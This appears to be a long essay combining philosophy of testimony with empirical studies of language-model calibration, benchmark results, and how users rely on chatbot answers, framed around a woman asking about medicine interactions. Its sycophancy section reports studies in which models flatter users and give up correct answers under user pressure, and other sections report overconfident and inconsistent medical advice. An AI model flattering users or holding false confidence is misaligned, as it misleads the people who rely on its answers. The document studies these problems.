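With a threshold of 75%, model A always reports 80% confidence, so it answers everything and scores 80 − 60 = 20. Model B declines the 30 doubtful questions and scores 67 − 9 = 58. If B answered those too, it would also score 20. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the broader point that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it answers.

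Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. With stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. The models' behavior was therefore overconfident, regardless of any confidence they might have expressed in words.

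A crude remedy worked fairly well. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. With no stated penalty, this reduced GPT-5's right answers from 49% to 42% and its wrong ones from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, but most people asking about medicines would surely want it. Zagzebski's reply to Keren also requires it, because she assumes an authority that withholds an answer when it should.

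Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The woman could tell her model that she would much rather have no answer than a wrong "safe", but she would need evidence that it adjusts to such a request by the right amount.

### Measurements from late 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, led AA-Omniscience v1.1 by answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or partially answered the remaining 9% or so. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time.

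Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The figures above imply a rate of somewhat more than half for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high) had the lowest rates, both 4%. Neither was as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2, so they must have declined more often. For example, a model with a 4% hallucination rate that got 60% of the questions right would be wrong on fewer than 2% and decline most of the rest. Such a model would leave more of the woman's questions unanswered, but about 97% of its full answers would be true.

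A model with little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it probably declined most of the questions. Readers need both the hallucination rate and the accuracy to tell a knowledgeable, cautious model from one that hardly ever answers.

These results are much better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions. The newer version of the test is harder, so the improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.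 But the test measures recall across broad fields, and the woman couldn't learn even from its health results how a model does on rare interactions, or how much a search engine would help.

The largest running record of models' stated confidence is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Each model answers and states its confidence as a percentage. In early December 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39 points. Scale Labs calculates this error by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. When the test first appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had errors above 80 points.

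Calibration error can fall this much just because accuracy rises. A model that always reported 94% confidence would have an error of 84 points when it was right 10% of the time and 39 points at today's accuracy, though it would be no better at recognizing its mistakes. The second model on the leaderboard is more encouraging, because it had an error of only 20 points at 46.5% accuracy, while the next model had almost the same accuracy and an error of 51 points.

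The test probably also exaggerates overconfidence, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong. Suppose a tester kept only the 20 questions that model B got wrong. Its average confidence on them would be 51% and its accuracy zero, although it is perfectly calibrated on the full hundred. The makers didn't use later models to select the questions, but those models may make many of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate overconfidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A revised version of the test, last updated in September 2026, is meant to remove such errors.

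ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used questions that no company had seen. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but five of the fifteen did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mainly because it was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

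ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is a weak basis for separating accuracy from calibration, because it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score is also not a pure measure of calibration, as models A and B show by having different scores and the same calibration error of 0. Their more direct comparison of confidence with accuracy is more informative. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat *under*confident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal among language models. Newer models than these have since appeared, and nobody should assume that they inherited either fault.

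### What training does to confidence

A language model has two kinds of confidence, and they can differ. One is the probability it assigns to an answer as it generates the words, which most users never see. The other is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is.

Pretraining tends to make the probabilities a model assigns to sentences well calibrated. If a model systematically gave its likelier sentences too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would fit the training text better, so training pushes the model to do that. Later stages of training lack this correction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers.

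*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. On exam questions from 57 subjects, accuracy rose by about 5 points, while the average calibration error rose from about 6 points to about 22. The training caused most of the increase in calibration error, and presenting the questions in chat format added a little.

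They also showed each model the same answer in two ways, as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. When the models gave percentages, the difference ranged from less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Presenting the answer as the user's made the models better calibrated without retraining. The woman could try this by pasting the answer into a new conversation as something she had read and asking for the probability that it is true. But the evidence comes from fairly small models, and a lower figure may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

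Training a model to reason at length can also make it overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and nothing else keeps the answers varied, the model's best strategy is to put all the probability on a single correct response. This is harmless on questions the model has mastered, but the model also learns to concentrate probability on one response when it is wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this kind of reward and tested it on competition mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though its accuracy improved.

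The damage is avoidable. Earlier methods combined a reward for calibration with the reward for correct answers, which reduced accuracy because the two rewards conflict when a model is overconfident. Ma and colleagues instead had the model write its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded the two parts separately. They scored the stated confidence partly against the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same question. Averaged over five mathematics tests, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

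Reasoning training may also affect discrimination differently from calibration. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence signal for choosing among several completed solutions. A model trained this way could resemble model C, with confidence figures that are too high but still in a useful order.

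Letting a finished model reason for longer, as distinct from training it to do so, mostly seems to help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain, at 0.121.

Better calibration in one subject may not carry over to another. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier training methods aimed at calibration reduced overconfidence somewhat, but that the models still tended to give high confidence to wrong answers on tests unlike their training questions. A question about a rare pair of medicines is probably unlike those training questions too. The woman might therefore get a trustworthy percentage for paracetamol, where the answer is almost certainly right anyway, and a misleading one for the drug she is worried about.

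## How closely users' trust follows a model's accuracy

A user who has never seen a model's test results has to judge it by what appears on her screen. Zagzebski's justification thesis allows her to believe the model if she conscientiously judges that doing so will get her the truth more often than working the matter out herself. How much this helps her depends on how accurate such judgments are. Several experiments have measured their accuracy, with mostly discouraging results.

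### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone in a hurry may use a chatbot's answer without trusting it much. When a model answers factual questions, researchers can measure *over-reliance* as the share of its wrong answers that a user accepts, and *under-reliance* as the share of its right answers that the user rejects.

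A high acceptance rate alone is not evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two people each accept 90 of its answers. Ann accepts exactly the right ones. Bob accepts all ten wrong answers and rejects ten right ones. If Carol accepts all 100, she over-relies on every wrong answer, but she ends up with 90 true beliefs to Bob's 80. Carol may have no better policy unless she can tell which answers are wrong.

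Under-reliance is easy to overlook because ignored good advice rarely makes the news. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 cases, or 14.6% of the total.

### What people learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, which they didn't show to participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

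The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Under Iizuka's formula for a user who believes only what she judges to be true, someone with that level of discernment would form beliefs that are right about 69% of the time from a source that is right 60% of the time. A very discerning user would reach 93% with the same source.

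On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and participants could not have known that the set was unusually hard. The difficulty of the questions is a less likely explanation for participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since that ability depends on which answers they believed more rather than how many they believed.

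In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". A woman who asks a chatbot to explain at length why her two medicines are safe together may therefore become more confident in the answer without being any better able to judge whether it is right.

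Expressing uncertainty in words worked better. People lowered their estimates when the model's answer expressed uncertainty, and their confidence followed accuracy more closely when the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. Participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time.

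### Sources and confidence labels

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of error directly. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. The model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
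|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help.

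The harm done by over-reliance and under-reliance depends on the model's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right on 950 of 1,000 such questions, those who saw both an explanation and sources would accept about 38 wrong answers and reject about 190 right ones. Under-reliance would then deprive them of five times as many true beliefs as over-reliance. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, over-reliance did far more damage. Advice to "be more sceptical of AI" can therefore help people who use an inaccurate model but harm those who use an accurate one.

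The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, against 24% for those who had links and didn't click. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, and they still got most of these questions wrong. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support, so links are a good sign only for users who are prepared to open them.

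A developer could instead display how confident the model is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong drug answer gave five times the correct starting dose.

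The researchers attached high-confidence and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike. High confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, so an arbitrary label affected people about as much as whether the answer was right. Such labels would presumably help people a little when accurate and mislead them just as much when inaccurate. In interviews, people also disagreed about what the labels mean. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

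People rated the medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others. But among those who saw a confidence indicator, this caution showed no sign of making them better at telling the right dose from the wrong one. Caution that doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones reduces over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance.

Trust changed sharply when Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about half a point after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one. So people adjust their trust once they learn whether an answer was right, but the woman with the medicines may never get that feedback.

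### When people consult an accurate model

In these experiments, people judged answers to questions that someone else had written. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), had people talk to the models themselves. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man's sudden, severe headache. Each of 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or what they already knew.

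Given the full written scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show how the models' advantage was lost. Relevant conditions came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message included only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

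Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions users finally listed. Users were right to drop most of the suggestions, but they chose which to drop hardly better than chance. If they had copied down every suggestion, about twice as many users would have listed a relevant condition, along with many irrelevant ones. A defender of preemption could fairly say that these people would have scored better by deferring more.

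The study used models from 2024 and participants who were not ill. A newer model may prompt users for missing symptoms, as a doctor would, which could close much of the gap. But Bean and colleagues also found that the usual advance tests of a model did not predict how well its users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. When other models simulated the patients, they did better than people did, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores.

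The reliability that matters to the woman is therefore that of her own beliefs when she consults this model as she actually does. It depends on what she types, what she leaves out, and which parts of the answer she takes away. Zagzebski's thesis also concerns the believer's own reliability, since it compares two ways *the believer* might reach the truth. The control group provides the closest available test of that comparison. A participant who judged that she would name the illness more reliably with a chatbot than with her usual methods was, on average, mistaken, although the chatbot alone would have named it much more reliably than she did.

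### Models that agree with their users

A user's own opinion can also change a model's answer. *Sycophancy* is the model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter her, even when she is wrong. Training on human ratings encourages it, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of instructions, one to put accuracy first and two to be more or less agreeable. All four versions got 53% or 54% of neutral exam questions right. Their accuracy differed widely on questions about common misconceptions, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most agreeable one 9%.

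Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People rated their trust in the ordinary version at an average of 4.26 out of 5. They gave the version that put accuracy first only 3.73, although it was better at resisting a user's mistakes. Extra agreeableness did not significantly increase trust over the ordinary version. The result does not show that people prefer false answers, because the researchers measured trust and accuracy on different tasks. People may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them.

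In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, those who got a sycophantic response about a personal conflict became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. They also rated the response higher. In the two experiments that compared trust in sycophantic and other chatbots, participants trusted the sycophantic one 6% to 9% more.

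*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports the opposite. Its participants chose to use and follow a sycophantic model 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a normal one. One likely reason for the difference is that people can catch a model agreeing with a factual error, but have nothing to check it against when it tells them they were right to be angry with a sister. Still, sycophancy seems hard to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most users did not notice it, and beginners who debugged machine-learning programs with a highly sycophantic model relied on the model too much and did badly.

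*The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that a warning works only if users notice it, understand it and think it relevant. It adds that people stop noticing repeated warnings, and may even read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. The banner did not detectably reduce their conviction that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship, though the data do not rule out a small effect.

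*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* by Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) reports that users' mistakes carried over into the model's advice, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the model copy their wrong rankings less often, but their errors still affected its advice.

### Whether a sincere user can be badly wrong

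*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that someone who reasons perfectly can go wrong in the same way as the users in these studies. The users' mistakes therefore need not come from wanting to hear that they were right. In the paper's example game, a player tries to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. She sees 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", but the real rule is just "even numbers". She tells the chatbot her guess, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example.

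Suppose 50 possible sets fit her rule and 5,000 fit the real one. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sets that obey the rule, 8-10-12 would be 100 times as likely under her guess as under the real rule, and she should become much more confident. But if it picked 8-10-12 because that set fitted her guess, it would have picked it under either rule, and the example gives her no evidence for her guess. A player who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses will keep growing more confident in a false belief, even though every example is genuine and the chatbot would get a perfect score for accuracy.

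Batista and Griffiths tried a version of this game with 557 people. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who used a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary version raised people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses.

For Zagzebski, being conscientious means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Unlike intellectual virtue, it does not require success, so such a player seems to qualify, however wrong she is, if she wants the truth, reasons well and has no reason to suspect the chatbot. Her trust could then be justified, much as Dr Jones could be justified in a diagnosis that an unknown virus had made false. She would still lack the virtue of choosing her sources well.

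The harder cases depend on how one reads the words "as well as one can". Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link that would have taken seconds to read. That is excusable in a quiz, but it would be careless in someone deciding whether to take two medicines together. The people who saw a warning about sycophancy are more puzzling. The warning gave them an undercutting defeater for the chatbot's support, and they trusted the chatbot less, yet they remained about as sure that they were in the right. They were not conscientious if they made no effort to correct for the flattery, but they may have been if they tried and failed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

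Zagzebski has a reasonable reply to the objection that this might seem to make conscientiousness too easy, since a sincere and gullible person could have it. She can say that trust in one's own faculties is also open to evidence. If someone learns that people can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations, she has a reason to doubt her own sense that an explanation is convincing. If she goes on relying on that sense as before, she is no longer doing as well as she can. The woman with the medicines can start to correct for this before she gets an answer, by mentioning everything she takes and any illness she has, asking whether the two medicines interact without saying what she hopes to hear, and deciding to open the source.

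## What a user gains by deferring: true belief, knowledge or understanding

If the woman takes these precautions and the chatbot correctly tells her that her two medicines are safe together, she has a true belief that she had good reason to form. It is less clear that she *knows* they are safe. Zagzebski treats knowing as something a person does rather than something she receives, and requires her to reach the truth because of her own virtuous act. Here the answer came almost entirely from the chatbot, so it is hard to say what the woman's act was.

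Zagzebski holds that a conscientious believer who gets a true belief from someone's testimony can, in the right conditions, gain knowledge. But this claim has to be consistent with the words "because of" in her definition. Jennifer Lackey argues that definitions of this kind either exclude much of what people learn from others or count lucky beliefs as knowledge.

### A visitor in Chicago

Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, argues against the view that anyone who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. She finds this view in Sosa, Greco and Wayne Riggs, and lists Zagzebski's work alongside theirs. In her main example, Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who happens to know the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east, and Morris believes it without hesitation.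 Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but that his belief is true because of what the passer-by knows and he did almost nothing to get it right.

She compares him with Fiona, who sees a barn from her car and believes that it is one. It is the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could so easily have been wrong. Yet her good eyesight contributed far more to her true belief than Morris's abilities did to his. Any standard for credit low enough to include Morris therefore also includes Fiona, and credit no longer separates knowledge from luck.

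One reply is that Morris doesn't know. Riggs calls believing a random stranger without reflection "terrible epistemic practice" in *Two problems of easy credit* (2008). Lackey answers that we would then know very little about the people we meet. If the woman in the next seat on a plane says her name is Amanda and she is a nurse, we couldn't tell from anything about her if she were lying. A student in his first physics class can't assess his teacher either.

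One of Greco's replies is that Morris deserves credit because he is good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Lackey grants that Morris would not have asked a toddler or a drunk, but this hardly explains why he is right about the tower. If Greco means the ability to tell an honest, competent stranger from a plausible liar, almost nobody has it. Greco also pointed out that people can share credit, so the passer-by's excellent contribution doesn't cancel Morris's. Lackey agrees that they can, but Greco still has to explain why Morris's small share is enough when Fiona's larger one isn't.

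Greco later answers that abilities are relative to an environment. Asking strangers works in Chicago, but recognizing barns by sight doesn't work among fake barns. Priest objects in *Risk Sensitive Credit* (2018) that a driver in Fiona's position would still pass an eye test and would be right about the clouds and the street signs. Greco can deny her the ability only by describing it narrowly, as telling real barns from fakes, but elsewhere he describes abilities broadly, which raises the generality problem again.

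Sosa's reply is the most promising. He thinks that a hearer deserves part of the credit for a true belief, just as a quarterback deserves part of the credit for a touchdown pass that a teammate had to catch. The hearer's competence must help explain why the belief is *correct*, not just why he holds it. That excludes Dr Jones, whose careful tests explain why she believes her patient has virus X but not why she is right. Sosa accepts that Fiona has a basic kind of knowledge.

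Lackey's best counterexample is Isabella, who works on a long proof for three days. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds another the next. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves much of the credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true. Sosa's later formulation seems to handle this case by requiring the belief's correctness to *fully* manifest some competence, which may belong only partly to the believer. Morris and the passer-by together have a competence that fully explains his success, while Isabella and her roommate succeed by coincidence. It remains unclear how much of the competence has to be the hearer's own.

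### The same case with a chatbot

Imagine two users who each have two chatbots. On questions like theirs, one chatbot is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Both users consult the better one and get the same true answer.

The careful user chose her chatbot because it had tested well on drug interactions. She listed everything she takes, asked a neutral question and opened the source. She could expect 95 true answers to 100 such questions, compared with 80 if she had picked a chatbot at random. Most of her success is due to the model and the pharmacologists behind its training text, but she contributed much more than Morris did. Lackey herself allows that someone who researches a doctor's background before consulting him may deserve some credit for the resulting belief. The careful user also seems to meet Zagzebski's conditions, since she wanted the truth, did what a careful person would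 do, and is right partly as a result.

The careless user opened the most convenient chatbot and believed the word "safe". She may resemble Morris, but she lacks his advantages. Priest points out that strangers who don't know the way usually say so, and that an ordinary visitor has some experience of asking for directions. A chatbot may guess instead. The careless user would have believed the worse chatbot just as readily. She is therefore closer to Fiona, because her good answer was surrounded by bad ones that she couldn't have told apart from it.

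The user would be better off if she had asked about two very common medicines. Nearly every current chatbot may be right about those, so her choice of chatbot would matter little, and if Morris knows where the tower is, she could know the answer too. Choosing a source carelessly therefore does the most harm where sources differ in quality. Even with common medicines, Zagzebski would want her to care whether the answer is true.

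Priest's own proposal suits these cases well, although she doesn't discuss chatbots. She holds that someone deserves credit for a true belief if she holds it because she assessed the risk of error reasonably accurately. The assessment can be unconscious, and it can be too cautious as well as too rash. Suppose a false belief about the medicines is nine times as bad as a true one is good. Believing an answer is then worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be true, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. So the careful user, at 95%, should believe the answer, while the careless one, whose way of choosing gives her 80%, should withhold belief. A third user who refused to believe any chatbot, whatever its record, would also assess the risk badly.

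On this account, the user has a real task but doesn't have to work out the pharmacology herself. She also gets no credit for effort alone. Priest imagines Buck, who refuses all help and finds the Sears Tower after thirteen hours, but Buck hasn't shown that he is a better thinker than Morris. The account is hardest to apply when the user can't see the risk. If a developer quietly replaced the good model with a worse one, the careful user's assessment would be wrong through no fault of hers, and a true answer might no longer count as knowledge.

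### A tool as part of the user's own ability

The problem of credit would largely disappear if the chatbot were part of the user's mind, because its competence would then be hers. Treating the chatbot as part of her mind goes further than treating the two as a hybrid agent, in which the expertise belongs to the person and the system together. It relies on the theory of extended cognition. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed the theory in 1998, argued that a tool can be part of a person's thinking, and not just an aid to it, if she has integrated it closely enough.

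The philosopher Duncan Pritchard applies the theory to education. Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, explains that schools want to develop students' own intellectual character, but also want them to use technology that may weaken it. If the technology becomes part of the student's mind, using it need not weaken her. For this to happen, Pritchard requires that the tool be highly integrated with the student's thinking and that she use it with intellectual virtue. She must also have a high degree of *cognitive agency*, the active use of her own abilities, so a student who passively accepts what appears on the screen has not extended her mind.

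Without such conditions, anyone with a phone might count as knowing almost everything on the internet. In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, Carter and Kallestrup describe the worry that extended cognition could cause such an explosion of knowledge.

Cassinadri is sympathetic to Pritchard's solution but doubts that it goes far enough. Philosophers don't agree on the conditions for extension, and teachers might not be able to recognize them in a classroom. Many useful tools may never meet them, and a tool that extends one ability may weaken another. Cassinadri therefore asks how much of the work the person still does. A driver who could find her own way but passively follows a navigation device uses it as a *substitute*. If she combines its directions with her memory of the route, it is a *complement*. If she couldn't find her way without it, its contribution is *constitutive*, though Cassinadri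 stresses that this alone doesn't make the device part of her mind.

The woman with the medicines could not work out the answer herself, so the chatbot's contribution is constitutive in this sense. She exercises some agency if she checks the source and asks what would change the answer, but probably not enough to satisfy Pritchard.

Conversation also makes integration difficult. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, distinguish several kinds of transparency. A tool is *phenomenologically* transparent if its user stops noticing it, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. It is *informationally* transparent if its user easily understands its output. Chatbots do well on both but badly on *reflective* transparency, because users can't see what data a model learned from or why it gave a particular answer.

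A chatbot's poor reflective transparency, meaning that users can see little of how it works, doesn't rule out cognitive extension, since nobody can see how her own memory works either. The more serious obstacle is that people tend to experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something like another person. A user who asks a chatbot a question and waits for the reply is treating it as a source, as she would a pharmacist.

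The conditions for extension may also conflict. A tool that the user no longer notices is well integrated, but Heersmink and colleagues argue that a smooth conversation can stop people from scrutinizing the answers. In early 2023, ChatGPT told one of them that Leonardo da Vinci had painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. A reader who doesn't know that Leonardo died in 1519 has no reason to question the date. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that chatbots should show sources and confidence scores, and accept that this will interrupt the conversation. Many chatbots now link to sources, though users often ignore the links.

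So ordinary conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't extend the user's own abilities. A pharmacist who has used the same model every day for years, and has learned to sense which of its answers need checking, comes closer to extending hers, though she would have to start again with a new model.

### Why understanding is harder to pass on

To judge a third medicine for herself, the woman would need some understanding of why the first two are safe together. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, describes understanding as a grasp of structures that are not themselves statements, such as how an engine works or how causes are connected. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, summarizes Zagzebski's view of understanding as seeing how pieces of information fit together.

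This is why Zagzebski thinks testimony can't pass on understanding. A chatbot might explain that the liver breaks the two medicines down by different routes, so neither slows the removal of the other. The woman can believe this, and perhaps know it, without seeing that a third medicine that blocks one of the routes could be dangerous. She has to make that connection herself. A teacher can at most create conditions in which a student is likely to make it. Jäger's preference for "Socratic" authorities has a similar basis.

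Other philosophers think the contrast between understanding and knowledge is less sharp. *Testifying Understanding* (2015) argues that testimony can convey "easy" understanding of simple matters, or of complex ones that the hearer already has the background to follow. If a station announcer says that a fallen tree has delayed the train, passengers surely understand why it is late. The same explanation of two medicines might therefore give a pharmacist understanding but give the woman only a sentence to remember. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* agrees with Zagzebski that a speaker can't simply give a hearer an understanding of a whole subject, but argues that the two can reach it by working together. A long exchange with a chatbot could be this kind of joint work.

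Zagzebski also says that understanding, unlike knowledge, has criteria that a person can check from the inside. Relying on that check makes sense for a mechanic, who can look at an engine and see whether the parts fit. It is riskier with a chatbot, because a false explanation can be as coherent as a true one. The woman would do better to predict what the chatbot will say about a third medicine, ask it, and then check the answer in a reference work.

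In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks whether ChatGPT could be a good teacher. She assumes that understanding depends on how well a person's whole system of beliefs fits together. If understanding required only a correct explanation, she says, an accurate chatbot could obviously provide it.

Malfatti doesn't think a teacher has to be sincere. She discusses Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution well because she thinks she has a duty to follow the scientific evidence. A good teacher does need *epistemic empathy*, an idea Malfatti developed with Jäger, which is the ability to see things from the student's position. Suppose a student sees flamingos at Lake Constance and assumes that they escaped from a zoo. An empathetic teacher realizes that he thinks the lake is too cold for them. She connects the birds with what he has already learned about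 climate change by pointing out that she and the student are both wearing shirts in November and reminding him of the green parrots they saw at school. A teacher also needs *epistemic care*, a concern for the student's intellectual good that leads her to act.

When Malfatti told ChatGPT that she had seen flamingos at the lake and found it weird, it offered three possible explanations (migration, escape and deliberate release), suggested whom to ask, and produced a version for a four-year-old. When she said that the Earth was flat, it corrected her and encouraged her to look at the evidence. Malfatti concludes that ChatGPT can sometimes behave as an empathetic and caring teacher would, but that it can't care about anyone's understanding.

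Malfatti's examples show that a chatbot can respond to a need the user hasn't stated, but not that anyone came to understand anything. The teacher's answer was good because it drew on what the student already knew, and the flamingo answer didn't do this. She accepts that ChatGPT was writing for types of average user. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could do better.

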